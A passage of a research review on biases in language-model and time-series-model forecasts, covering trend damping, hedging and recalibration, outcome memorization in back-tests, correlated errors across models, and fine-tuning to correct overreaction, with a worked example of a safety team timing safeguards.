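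Metaculus picked these cases for their large differences, so they are not evidence of what bots usually do, but they show how much one question can affect an average score. If a bot team gives the right answer 81% and its opponent gives it 0.7%, the team gains 475 points, which would raise its average over 99 questions by almost 5 points.

Bad misses, too, are evidence of a bias only if they lean in one direction. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) reports that AI agents did worse than a constant 50% forecast on about a quarter of its questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who is 75% sure of every answer would do the same, because a quarter of those answers would be wrong.

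The clearest sign that humans and language models share this bias comes from forecasts of AI progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a few famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI has since solved one. This example proves little by itself, because one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, and because solving a famous problem is a one-off event with no trend to extend. Alexander also notes that some experts don't think there is anything to explain. Still, if the pattern holds up, a model that matched the best human forecasters on AI progress would also match their bias.

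### Hedging and recalibration

Forecasters can give a crossing a low probability for reasons other than expecting the trend to flatten. They may hedge by moving every probability toward 50%, or they may favor the status quo and give too much probability to nothing changing. On the rising index, either habit would make the forecast probability of passing 125 too low, just as damping does.

Other questions can distinguish hedging, trend damping and status-quo preference. A hedger who moves each probability a quarter of the way to 50% gives 64% for passing 125 and 14% for passing 150, where the correct figures are 69% and 2%. A damping forecaster gives too little probability to both. Status-quo preference is harder to distinguish from damping on a trending series, but it should also appear on questions without a trend, such as whether a minister will resign this month, where damping alone would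 cause no error.

There is some evidence that language models hedge. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models that had seen both news and market prices gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that traders considered almost certain. But the comparison covers only outcomes that happened, and for those any lower probability looks like a mistake. Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rates that showed the same pattern. Shortly before the Federal Reserve cut rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, the market put it in the low 90s, and the AI system had dropped below 90%. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) notes the opposite error in models from 2023, which were often overconfident.

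If forecasts are consistently too timid or too bold, a simple correction can improve them. The usual method, Platt scaling, takes the log odds of each forecast p and fits two constants to past results:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Setting b above 1 corrects hedging by pushing forecasts away from 50%, and setting it below 1 corrects overconfidence by pulling them toward 50%. The constant a shifts all forecasts toward Yes or No. When Metaculus applied this adjustment to bot forecasts from the first half of 2025, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger estimated that the best models were improving by the same amount each year on ForecastBench, although the two figures come from different questions.

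The size of the improvement doesn't show whether the bots were underconfident or overconfident. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 67% and one who always says 93% are both off by about 13 points, and correcting either would improve the Brier score by about 0.016. Concluding that the bots hedged would require the fitted b or a comparison of their probabilities with how often the events happened.

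Developers also disagree about whether newer systems need the correction. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that recalibrates its forecasts as a last step and was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on past ForecastBench questions. Cassi skips that step because it finds current models broadly well calibrated. The bots' better results since 2025 don't resolve this disagreement, because a Brier score can improve without any change in calibration, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out. The bots may simply have become better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

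Even good calibration wouldn't rule out flattening. A forecaster who damps trends might answer many questions with 29% or 71%. Nine-tenths of these answers are correct probabilities for questions unrelated to trends. The rest concern the two indices above. The forecaster gives a 29% chance that the rising index passes 125, when the correct probability is 69%, and a 71% chance that the falling index stays above 75, when the correct probability is 31%. Overall, events given 29% happen 33% of the time and those given 71% happen 67% of the time, which looks like mild overconfidence on a calibration chart. Platt scaling would therefore pull every forecast slightly toward 50%, including the nine-tenths that were already right, and leave the index forecasts more than 30 points off.

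## Where the errors could come from

A language model inherits the human bias toward flattening trends only if the bias comes from what people wrote. A model could also learn to flatten trends from the data itself. Someone who has watched many sales series level off will expect the next one to level off too. A network trained on the same series might predict the same thing, even if its training data included no human forecasts.

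The table lists four possible sources of error. They can act together, and some of them can also push forecasts too high.

| Possible source | What it predicts | Evidence on trends |
|---|---|---|
| Copying human forecasts in the training text | Errors follow the published forecasts on each topic and weaken when the numbers have no label | Almost none; the main experiments are about gambles |
| Learning typical growth rates | Steep trends come out too shallow and shallow ones too steep, with or without a label, and more so when the data are noisy | Direct, but mostly from networks trained on numbers, not text |
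| Outdated knowledge | Errors grow with the time since the cutoff and shrink when the prompt includes recent data | Indirect |
| Post-training | A base model and the assistant made from it make different errors | Direct for one model family, whose forecasts became steeper |

### Copying what people wrote

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) proposes two ways a model can pick up a bias by copying. It can infer a preference from behaviour that doesn't reveal one, or imitate behaviour that is explicitly described as a bias in the text.

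In a test of the first possible source, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B were told about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. People had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, and so on. Anyone would take the larger amount, so these choices don't show which currency people like. Both models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when they were told that people had given up money to get Tenits.

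The experiments on the second mechanism used loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The models could accept or reject coin tosses that won $6 on one side and lost $2 or more on the other. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is 1 when losses and gains count equally. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5 has a λ of about 1.35, the average of 6/4 and 6/5.

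In one experiment, the models first read invented results from a study of human participants. When the results showed loss aversion, GPT-4o's loss-aversion coefficient (λ) was about 1.24 and Qwen's was 1.74. When the results showed the opposite, the coefficients were 1.07 and 0.93. It made little difference whether the study had 43 participants or 10,583, although a small sample is much weaker evidence of how people behave.

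The models then read the abstract of one of three real reviews of loss aversion, which put the human λ at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07. They showed more loss aversion after reading abstracts that reported more of it. GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the first abstract and 1.04 after the last, compared with 1.09 when it read nothing. Qwen's λ moved much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its λ was 1.52 and 1.08. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on a bias can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If this applied to trends, papers about people's flat forecasts could teach models to make similar forecasts.

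There are several reasons to doubt that it does. The instructions in the last experiment told the models to answer using only the text provided, so they may have done some of the copying because they were told to. Reading a paper in the prompt, as the models did, may also work differently from training on it among billions of other documents. Finally, loss aversion is a preference rather than a belief like a forecast, and Bini and colleagues found that large models answered like humans mainly on questions about preferences.

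The little evidence available on trends counts against copying. A summary of research on investors' extrapolation made GPT-4o extrapolate less in its stock-market forecasts. If it had copied the investors' behavior, it would have extrapolated more.

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, make a more general objection. They accept that training text contains human biases, but think that copying alone doesn't explain which biases will appear or why they persist across models, and can't easily explain errors that people don't make.

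The training text includes solar forecasts that were far too low and nuclear forecasts that were far too high, so copying from it could explain an error in either direction after the fact. But copying is a poor explanation for the median forecasts of Brazilian prices that were millions of times too high, because few people can have published forecasts like these.

Scholten and colleagues suggest looking at how information is distributed in the training text. They argue that models learn statistical patterns accurately but have no good way of checking where the information came from, so a model can mistake repetition for evidence. If a thousand news articles repeat one agency's projection and the actual figures appear in a single table, the projection could influence the model far more. A testable prediction is that a model's error should depend on how often the text repeats a forecast, not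 on how many independent forecasters made it. But their framework is theoretical, and they don't test it on trends.

### Learning how fast things usually grow

Harvey and Reimers attributed people's errors to adaptation, in which people expect a series to grow about as fast as the series they are used to. A language model could learn the same typical rates from the price tables and production statistics in its training text, and would then share the human bias without having inherited it.

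*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) introduced a way to measure such expectations. The method uses each of the model's answers to build the next question, and after enough rounds the answers reflect the model's expectations before it saw any data. GPT-4's expectations about everyday quantities were broadly similar to people's. That fits adaptation, but GPT-4 could also have learned them from people's guesses. The method could in principle show which growth rates a model treats as normal.

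Networks trained on numerical series provide better evidence, because they have no written forecasts to copy. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, tested one of them, Chronos-Bolt, on artificial series made of a known trend, a seasonal pattern and noise. The slope of its forecast over the next 24 steps was 0.80 times the true slope for straight lines, 0.49 times for trends that were already levelling off and 0.36 times for exponential growth. So a network can damp trends without being trained on human text.

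The damping also helps with weak trends and hurts with strong ones, as one would expect. On real data, Chronos-Bolt beat conventional methods on 78% of the series with weak trends but on only 44% of those with strong trends.

Chronos-Bolt clearly forecast too little growth on the exponential series, where it scored 0.36, but this isn't good evidence that it neglected compounding. A conventional method that can only continue a straight line scored 0.98 on the same series, so those curves probably didn't bend much over the forecast period.

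In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar damping in three other networks, Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto. They then trained Chronos-2 further on exponential series alone, and its performance on such series improved by more than 50% on several measures. This is close to a direct test of the typical-growth explanation, since changing the growth in the network's training data changed its forecasts accordingly. However, further training on all 28 kinds of series in their test set improved its performance only marginally, so training data may be only part of the explanation.

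These networks also seem to make the opposite error on noisy series. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, a 2026 paper on Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, reports signs that the models overestimate persistence when it is low. It suggests that the cause may be the training data, which lean heavily toward cyclical series. People show the same combination of damping steep trends and overreacting to noise.

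Another possible cause is the training objective. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) examined its effect in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*. Suppose half of all series resembling the one shown climb to 200 and the other half stay at 100. A network trained to minimize squared error will forecast the average, 150, which is wrong in every case. A network trained to assign probabilities to separate values can give 50% to each outcome. Language models are trained in the second way, and Yu and colleagues found that such networks drift toward the average much less. Chronos-Bolt was trained with pinball loss, which pulls a single forecast toward the median, so some of its damping may not carry over to language models.

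A low forecast can also come from a pull toward the average of the series shown, rather than from an expectation about how growth usually goes. The two are hard to tell apart on a rising series. Once growth has levelled off, the average is lower than the latest values, so a pull toward it would make the forecast fall, whereas an expectation that growth usually stops would keep it flat. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) includes an S-curve that had already levelled off near 200. Over the next 48 steps, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128, TimesFM-2.5 a fall to 98 and Chronos-2 a fall to 146. The paper doesn't establish why the models forecast these declines.

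The most relevant result on language models counts against this explanation. Merrill and colleagues found that the larger Llama 3.1 base model extended unlabelled epidemics further than the smaller one. If larger models had learned typical growth better and applied it, they should have overshot less.

An experiment with an invented world could test whether a model's forecasts are pulled toward typical growth rates or toward the human forecasts it has seen. The prompt would describe twenty industries that grew by about 30% a year, along with analysts who had always forecast 5%. The model would then forecast a new, noisy series that has been growing by 15%. Its forecast should be below 15% if it copies the analysts and above 15% if it has learned the typical rate. Swapping the two rates would check that the model doesn't simply prefer high or low numbers.

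This experiment would test only what a model learns from a prompt. To test the effect of training, a researcher could further train some copies of one base model on published forecasts and others on the outcomes alone. Nobody seems to have run either experiment.

### Mistaking the past for the present

A model can use the right growth rate and still give a forecast that looks flat. Suppose a quantity doubles every six months and stood at 100 when the model's training data ended. A year later it stands at 400, and a user asks where it will be in another year. The correct answer is 1,600. A model that treats the end of its training data as the present starts from 100 and answers 400, which looks like a forecast of no growth because the quantity is already at 400.

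This error should disappear when the prompt gives the current value, which distinguishes it from real trend damping. It therefore can't explain errors on series whose latest values are in the prompt, but it is a more plausible cause of forecasts that place scientific advances too late or underestimate AI progress.

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) measured how models' accuracy changes as their knowledge ages. Their test, Daily Oracle, uses a language model to write questions from each day's news. They tested models that are now outdated on 31,510 of these questions, covering January 2020 to December 2024. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%.

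| Model | Knowledge cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 77% | 78% | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 71% | 71% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 41% | 43% |

Accuracy started to fall before the cutoff, probably because the training data contained less text about the most recent months. A model's knowledge can therefore be more out of date than its official cutoff suggests. Accuracy often fell faster after the cutoff, but GPT-4's accuracy on true-or-false questions fell faster before it.

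Giving the models five relevant news articles generally helped, but accuracy still declined over time. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles older than its cutoff than with no articles. When the models were given the article that contained the answer, accuracy was close to 90%, but most models still did slightly worse on newer questions. Dai and colleagues think this is because the models' internal representations were out of date, although the newer questions could also have been a little harder.

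Daily Oracle shows that models' accuracy declines as their knowledge ages, but not that ageing makes their forecasts too flat. The answers to questions about events before the cutoff may be in the training data, so part of the decline may come from no longer having those answers rather than from worse forecasting. Dai and colleagues also counted right and wrong answers, which doesn't show whether the models predicted too little change. A better test would be to have several versions of one model, with different training cutoffs, forecast the same fast-growing quantity. If outdated knowledge is the problem, the versions with the oldest data should give the lowest forecasts.

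### When a model remembers the outcome

To avoid waiting for outcomes, researchers often run back-tests, in which they ask a model to forecast a past event as if it were still in the future. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, checked whether a model can ignore information from its training. They gave Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 the US interest rate, inflation and economic growth on 80 dates between 2005 and 2025 and asked them to forecast each figure one year ahead. They told the models to use no information from the three years before each date or from any time after it, apart from the figures in the prompt.

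They then repeated each question with the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. A model that followed the instructions should have given much the same forecasts, but all three models failed this test. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

For example, the figures available in November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Given the real date, the models mostly identified the start of a recession and gave low forecasts for all three quantities. Given the 2030 date, they put more emphasis on the risk of inflation and gave higher forecasts. In a second version of the test, which allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, Qwen3 justified its August 2008 forecast by citing a sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009, most of which hadn't happened yet.

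A model's memory of what happened can hide a bias. US interest rates stayed near zero from 2010 to 2012, and models given the real dates forecast that they would. When the same figures were dated 2030, the models often forecast higher rates. A back-test with the real dates would therefore have missed their tendency to expect rates to return to more normal levels.

Memorized history can also make a model appear to have a bias it lacks. Suppose a researcher shows a model house prices up to 2005 and it forecasts a fall. The forecast may come from training data about the crash rather than a general tendency to predict that booms will end early. A test built from famous bubbles would then make the model look prone to premature flattening, even though it might extend a new boom much too far.

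The date could cause some of the differences. Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month in the fake date. But Eliseev and Seleznev mostly found smaller differences between future dates than between real and fake dates. They tested only models that answer without extended reasoning. Still, a genuine forecast resembles the 2030 condition more than the back-test, because the model hasn't memorized the outcome.

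### What post-training changes

Post-training could in principle push forecasts either way, depending on whether raters prefer cautious answers or bold ones. The July 2026 paper *OptimismBench* appears to show such an effect on probabilities. It asked 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as whether someone will pass an exam. Each model estimated the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure, and received the score

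$$\text{Skew} = P(\text{success}) - \big(100 - P(\text{failure})\big)$$

with both probabilities in percent. *OptimismBench* treats a positive score as optimism and a negative one as pessimism. The 14 optimistic models scored from +4.2 to +16.6, and the two pessimistic ones, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored −5.1 and −7.7.

However, the score is the sum of the two probabilities minus 100, so it treats success and failure identically. A model scores +20 whether it gives 80% to success and 40% to failure or the reverse. An optimistic model whose probabilities add up to 100%, such as 80% for success and 20% for failure, scores 0. The results show that most models give too much probability to whichever outcome the question mentions, but not that they favour good outcomes. *OptimismBench* notes that GPT-5.4-mini rated both outcomes too high.

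However the score is interpreted, comparing base models with their chat versions shows that post-training doesn't push all models in the same direction. It lowered the score in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points. For example, Qwen3-8B went from +16.1 to +2.1, and Llama 3.1 70B from −3.1 to +12.2. The Llama 3.1 base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so their starting scores are less certain, but the direction of the shift is the same within each family.

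Even real optimism couldn't explain why post-training made Llama 3.1 extend unlabelled epidemics so much further, because a list of numbers without a label isn't good or bad news.

Post-training doesn't erase what a model learned earlier. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained two small base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on their own and each other's instruction data. Across 32 cognitive biases, models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. The same was true of the versions of Llama 2 and Mistral they checked.

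The grouping was fairly loose, scoring 0.10 for shared bases and 0.03 for shared instruction data, where 1 means perfectly separate groups. None of the 32 biases involved extending a trend. Itzhak and colleagues also varied only the example answers that models learn to imitate, not the later training in which raters reward some answers over others. One would expect a preference for cautious or bold forecasts to enter at that later stage.

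There is no direct evidence yet that post-training makes any model flatten a trend too early. The Llama 3.1 experiment did not test forecasts of exponential growth that continues or of dates for future advances, and a base model still needs to be compared with the assistant trained from it on both.

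## Effects on planning and ways to correct forecasts

The clearest reports of people acting on language models' forecasts come from betting and trading. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes two founders of forecasting startups. One said his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. The other said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Their systems usually consist of an ordinary frontier model and a program that leads it through lengthy research. Alexander believes both, but he relies on their own accounts, and people whose systems had lost money would have had less reason to tell him.

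Governments use automated forecasts too, though not necessarily from language models. The OECD's *AI in Government* lists a Swedish agency that forecasts GDP with machine learning whose logic officials can inspect. In intelligence work and AI safety, automated forecasting is still mostly a proposal. *LLMs to Fill the Void* argues that US intelligence agencies should forecast with language models, and describes improvements in their forecasting as largely unrealized. In his November essay, Alexander expects that people in AI safety would quickly use automated forecasts in policy and grantmaking if the systems could forecast AI progress, but the systems have done unusually badly on that subject.

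Planners also need to know what will happen if they take some action. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional questions about a year ago, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead planners about cause. As Alexander points out, a bad economy can bring the opposition to power, so a forecast of a bad economy if the opposition wins doesn't mean that its victory would cause one. The Institute is studying the difference between what an event predicts and what it causes with Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

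Nobody seems to have published a case in which a language model's forecast changed a safety plan, so the possible consequences are easier to see in a hypothetical example.

### A threshold sixteen months away

Suppose a safety team tracks a capability measure like METR's time horizon. It stands at 10 hours and doubles every four months, and the team needs new safeguards before it reaches 160 hours. That is four doublings away, or 16 months.

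Now suppose the team asks a model that damps the trend. The model forecasts φ doublings in the first four months, φ² in the next four, and so on, so its forecast after n four-month periods is

$$h_n = 10 \times 2^{\,\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^n}$$

| φ | Forecast time to 160 hours | Forecast level at month 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (growth speeds up) | 13 months | 344 hours |
| 1 (doubling time stays at four months) | 16 months | 160 hours |
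| 0.95 | 18 months | 115 hours |
| 0.9 | 22 months | 85 hours |
| 0.85 | 30 months | 65 hours |
| 0.8 | never | 51 hours |

At φ = 0.8 the exponent approaches 4 without reaching it, so the forecast never reaches 160 hours. A small change in φ can therefore turn a forecast that is six months late into one that gives the team nothing to prepare for.

New data probably won't show which forecast is right before the team has to act. If the safeguards take 12 months to build, the team has to start in month 4. By then the measure will be 20 hours if it keeps doubling on schedule, 18.7 hours if φ is 0.9 and 17.4 hours if φ is 0.8. Those differences are too small to detect with measurements as noisy as METR's, whose confidence interval for a model with a 12-hour horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours.

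If the doublings continue, a team that trusts the forecast with φ = 0.9 starts in month 10 and finishes in month 22, which leaves it exposed for six months. If it trusts the forecast with φ = 0.8 instead, it may never start.

The opposite error is to forecast continued doubling when growth is about to slow. The team then starts in month 4 and finishes in month 16. If the true φ is 0.9, the safeguards are ready six months early, which does little harm. If it is 0.8, the measure is at 51 hours in month 16 and never reaches 160 hours, so the team has built safeguards that it may not need.

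Which error is worse depends on the costs. Suppose the safeguards cost $2 million and would prevent $20 million of damage if the measure reached 160 hours. They are worth building if the chance of reaching 160 hours is above 10% (2 divided by 20). A flattening bias that lowers the model's estimate from 80% to 40% wouldn't change this decision, but one that lowers it from 15% to 5% would. If the safeguards cost $12 million instead, the cutoff is 60%, and the drop from 80% to 40% would change the decision.

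A team with cheap safeguards and a lot to lose should care more about how the model treats fast outcomes than about the median date. Upper quantiles that are too low are also more dangerous for it than ones that are too high. The reverse is true when the team scales its spending to the forecast, for example by hiring evaluators in proportion to the 90% value, because an explosive forecast could then use up the whole budget. This reasoning leaves out the effect of false alarms, which may make it harder for a team to get money the next time.

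### Asking several models

Averaging several models' forecasts can reduce errors on which the models differ, but not errors they share. If three models all predict that the 160-hour threshold will be reached in 22 months, and it is actually reached in 16, their average is still six months too late.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors (probability minus outcome) averaged 0.77 across the pairs. Because the models may have known some of the answers from training, Spiro also calculated the average after excluding the 27% of questions on which all three were nearly certain and right. It was 0.78.

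If k forecasters have equally variable errors, with variance σ² and correlation r between each pair, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{1 + (k-1)\,r}{k}$$

Averaging three models with a correlation of r = 0.77 leaves 85% of a single model's variance. With r = 0.2, which is in the range Spiro cites for human forecasters, it would leave 47%. Spiro concludes that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, but the 85% figure implies about 1.2.

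However, the correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it looks, because each error is a forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random probabilities, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for questions that resolve Yes half the time. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Calculating the correlation separately for questions that resolved Yes and those that resolved No would avoid this problem.

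A better reason to distrust the average is that all three models gave Yes too much probability, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. Averaging can't remove a bias that every model shares, whatever the correlation. The questions weren't specifically about trends, so this result doesn't show that models share a tendency to flatten them. But all six models in CUSP predicted, on average, that scientific advances would come later than they did, and averaging the models' predictions would still have given dates that were too late.

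Spiro also argues that the models inherited their biases from people. He sorted the questions into five subjects and compared the models' average error with that of Metaculus forecasters. For questions that resolved before ChatGPT came out, the correlation across subjects was 0.87. On technology, both overestimated the probability of Yes by about 25 percentage points. But five subjects are very few, and the technology figure comes from only 16 questions. The models and forecasters were also scored on the same outcomes, and anyone would have looked too optimistic about technology if most of the events in those 16 questions failed to happen. If the result holds up, the shared bias on technology was to expect too much, which is hard to reconcile with premature flattening.

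### When people consult a model

A biased forecast can also spread if many people consult the same model before making their own forecasts. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. He fitted the equation

$$p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,(o - p_{\text{before}}) + \beta_2\,(p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{before}})$$

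Here p_before is the crowd's last forecast before November 2022, p_after is its first forecast after 1 February 2023, and o is the outcome. β₁ accounts for the crowd moving toward the truth as news comes in, and β₂ measures any further movement toward the models' forecasts.

The estimate of β₂ was 0.023 (p = 0.36). So if the models' forecast was 10 points above the crowd's, the crowd moved up about 0.23 points more than the outcome alone would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

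This is weak evidence that models have no influence, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also measured the change only about two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have relied on it. The model forecasts it used came from later models that nobody could have consulted at the time. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so had little reason to copy them.

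*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence from an experiment. In November 2023, 991 participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, including the number of AI papers posted on arXiv in December and the Bitcoin network's hash rate (its total computing power). Each participant could chat with one of three assistants: GPT-4-Turbo told to follow the practices of superforecasters, the same model told to be overconfident and ignore base rates, or, in the control group, a weaker model told not to forecast.

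The average error was 24% lower with the good assistant than in the control group, and 28% lower with the biased one. The difference between those two could be due to chance. Everyone had some kind of AI assistant, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one.

Schoenegger and colleagues also asked the assistants for their own forecasts. The good assistant's forecasts were 49% too low for the hash rate and 55% too low for AI papers, as one would expect from premature flattening. But its training data ended in April 2023 and it couldn't search the web, so it may have started from an old value or not known the level at all. The biased assistant's forecasts were 57% too high for the hash rate and 322% too high for AI papers.

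A forecast that is much too low can still help people whose own forecasts would be even less accurate. On the question about AI papers, people with the good assistant had less than half the average error of the control group. On the question about Bitcoin's hash rate, they did no better than the control group, and many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of Bitcoin. The biased assistant helped most on that question, probably because its high numbers raised forecasts that would otherwise have been far too low.

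The hash-rate question also changes the overall result. Without it, the good assistant cut the average error by 41% and the biased one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues also used medians to measure each group's accuracy as a crowd. On the remaining five questions, the median-based error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the biased assistant. So the biased assistant reduced people's average error but made them less accurate as a crowd. It probably prevented wild guesses while pulling ordinary forecasts in the wrong direction. The same could happen to a planning team whose members all consult one model that flattens trends. Their forecasts would look more sensible and agree more closely, but taking the median would no longer cancel their errors.

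### Training a model on correct forecasts

Changing the prompt has had limited success. Warning models that a trend might break made little difference on fast-growing series, and telling them to act as rational investors raised their share of rational answers by only a few percentage points. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* tested a stronger measure by training the model further on examples of correct forecasts.

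The researchers repeated Afrouzi and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-32B, again at six levels of persistence ρ. They gave the model each AR(1) series, which had an average of zero, as text instead of a chart, and asked how much it would change over the next one and two periods. Because the model forecast two periods ahead in every round, it forecast every value twice, and the researchers could regress its errors on its revisions:

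$$x_{t+1} - F_t x_{t+1} = a + b\,(F_t x_{t+1} - F_{t-1} x_{t+1}) + \text{noise}$$

F_t x_{t+1} is the forecast of the next value made at time t, and F_{t−1} x_{t+1} is the forecast of the same value made one period earlier. If b is −0.456, then for every 10 points the model raised its forecast, the outcome fell short of the new forecast by 4.56 points on average. The table shows b, the error-revision coefficient (negative means overreaction), for the original model, the same model with two added instructions, and the fine-tuned model.

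| Persistence ρ | Original | "Rational investor" role | Warning about extrapolation | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.456 | −0.472 | −0.438 | −0.073 |
| 0.2 | −0.448 | −0.460 | −0.344 | −0.059 |
| 0.4 | −0.365 | −0.391 | −0.286 | −0.068 |
| 0.6 | −0.362 | −0.382 | −0.224 | −0.045 |
| 0.8 | −0.315 | −0.311 | −0.155 | −0.003 |
| 1.0 | −0.260 | −0.255 | −0.150 | −0.027 |

The original model overreacted at all six levels, most strongly on pure noise, as people do. The role made almost no difference. The warning, a definition of extrapolation bias with an instruction to avoid it, halved the coefficient at ρ = 0.8 but hardly changed it on pure noise. After fine-tuning, none of the six coefficients was statistically different from zero.

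For training, the researchers generated 128 new series at each level of persistence, which gave about 30,000 examples. Each example paired a prompt with the best possible forecast, calculated from the formula. Training on these forecasts is more efficient than training on the values that came next in the series, because those values include random noise.

They used a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small correction to some of them:

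$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

W₀ is one of the model's original matrices, x is its input and h is its output. Training changes only A and B, which are much smaller. If W₀ is 5,000 by 5,000, it contains 25 million numbers. If A has 16 rows and B has 16 columns, together they contain 160,000, less than 1% as many. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. The researchers stopped training when the forecasts no longer improved on a separate set of series. The whole process cost a few hundred dollars.

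All of the published results come from series that the model had not seen in training. The paper gives no figures for the bias on the training series, so one can't tell how much larger the remaining bias is on new series. The test series had the same six levels of persistence as the training series. The correction therefore carried over to new numbers, but the researchers didn't test it on other kinds of AR(1) series or on growing series.

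The spread of the forecasts confirms much of the improvement. On pure noise, the best forecast is always zero, but the original model's one-step forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9, nearly as large as the series' own 20. Fine-tuning reduced the forecasts' standard deviation to 4.0. At ρ = 0.6, the best forecasts have a standard deviation of 15, compared with 24.9 for the original model's forecasts and 14.8 for the fine-tuned model's.

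The original model's forecasts varied about as much as the series at every level of persistence below 1, as would happen if the model mostly repeated the latest value. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking for changes from the latest value, which the researchers did to imitate how people start from the last point on a chart. Asking for the next value itself might have produced less overreaction from the start.

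The two-step forecasts improved much less. For ρ between 0 and 0.4, they should have averaged about zero, but the fine-tuned model's averaged about 6, compared with 2 to 3 for the original. The coefficient b doesn't register this error, because a constant shift ends up in a. Poor two-step forecasts can even make b look better. On pure noise, if the two forecasts of each value are unrelated, b is roughly

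$$-\frac{\text{Var}(\text{one-step forecasts})}{\text{Var}(\text{one-step forecasts}) + \text{Var}(\text{two-step forecasts})}$$

The fine-tuned model's standard deviations of 4.0 and 12.1 give a b of about −0.10, close to the reported −0.073. If its two-step forecasts had been perfect, with no variance, b would have been −1. So the coefficient on pure noise is small partly because the two-step forecasts were still bad.

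In a second test, *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* had Qwen3-32B forecast next month's return for companies in the S&P 500 from the previous 12 months. The researchers fine-tuned the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. A return 10 percentage points higher in the latest month raised the original model's forecast by 3.9 points. The rational-investor role increased this to 4.3 points, and the warning reduced it to 2.3. After fine-tuning, the higher return lowered the forecast by 1.2 points. Actual returns tended to reverse by only about 0.5 points, so fine-tuning overcorrected.

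Fine-tuning also made the stock forecasts too optimistic. The original model's average forecast was 1.1% a month, the same as the average return. The fine-tuned model's was 2.9%, which compounds to about 41% a year instead of 14%. A team that checked only for overreaction would have missed this bias. However, the fine-tuned forecasts had a weak positive relationship with actual returns, whereas the original forecasts had a weak negative one.

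A further problem with applying this method to premature flattening is that nobody knows the best forecast for AI progress, whereas anyone who knows ρ can calculate the best forecast for an AR(1) series. A team could train a model on artificial growth curves, but it would have to decide how many of them level off, and how soon. If 80% do, the model will probably learn to expect a plateau. Further training on exponential series improved the exponential forecasts of Chronos-2, a network trained on numbers, but nobody seems to have tried this with a language model.

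### A procedure for planners

Researchers have tested parts of the following procedure on language models, but not all of it. The numbers refer to the 160-hour threshold example.

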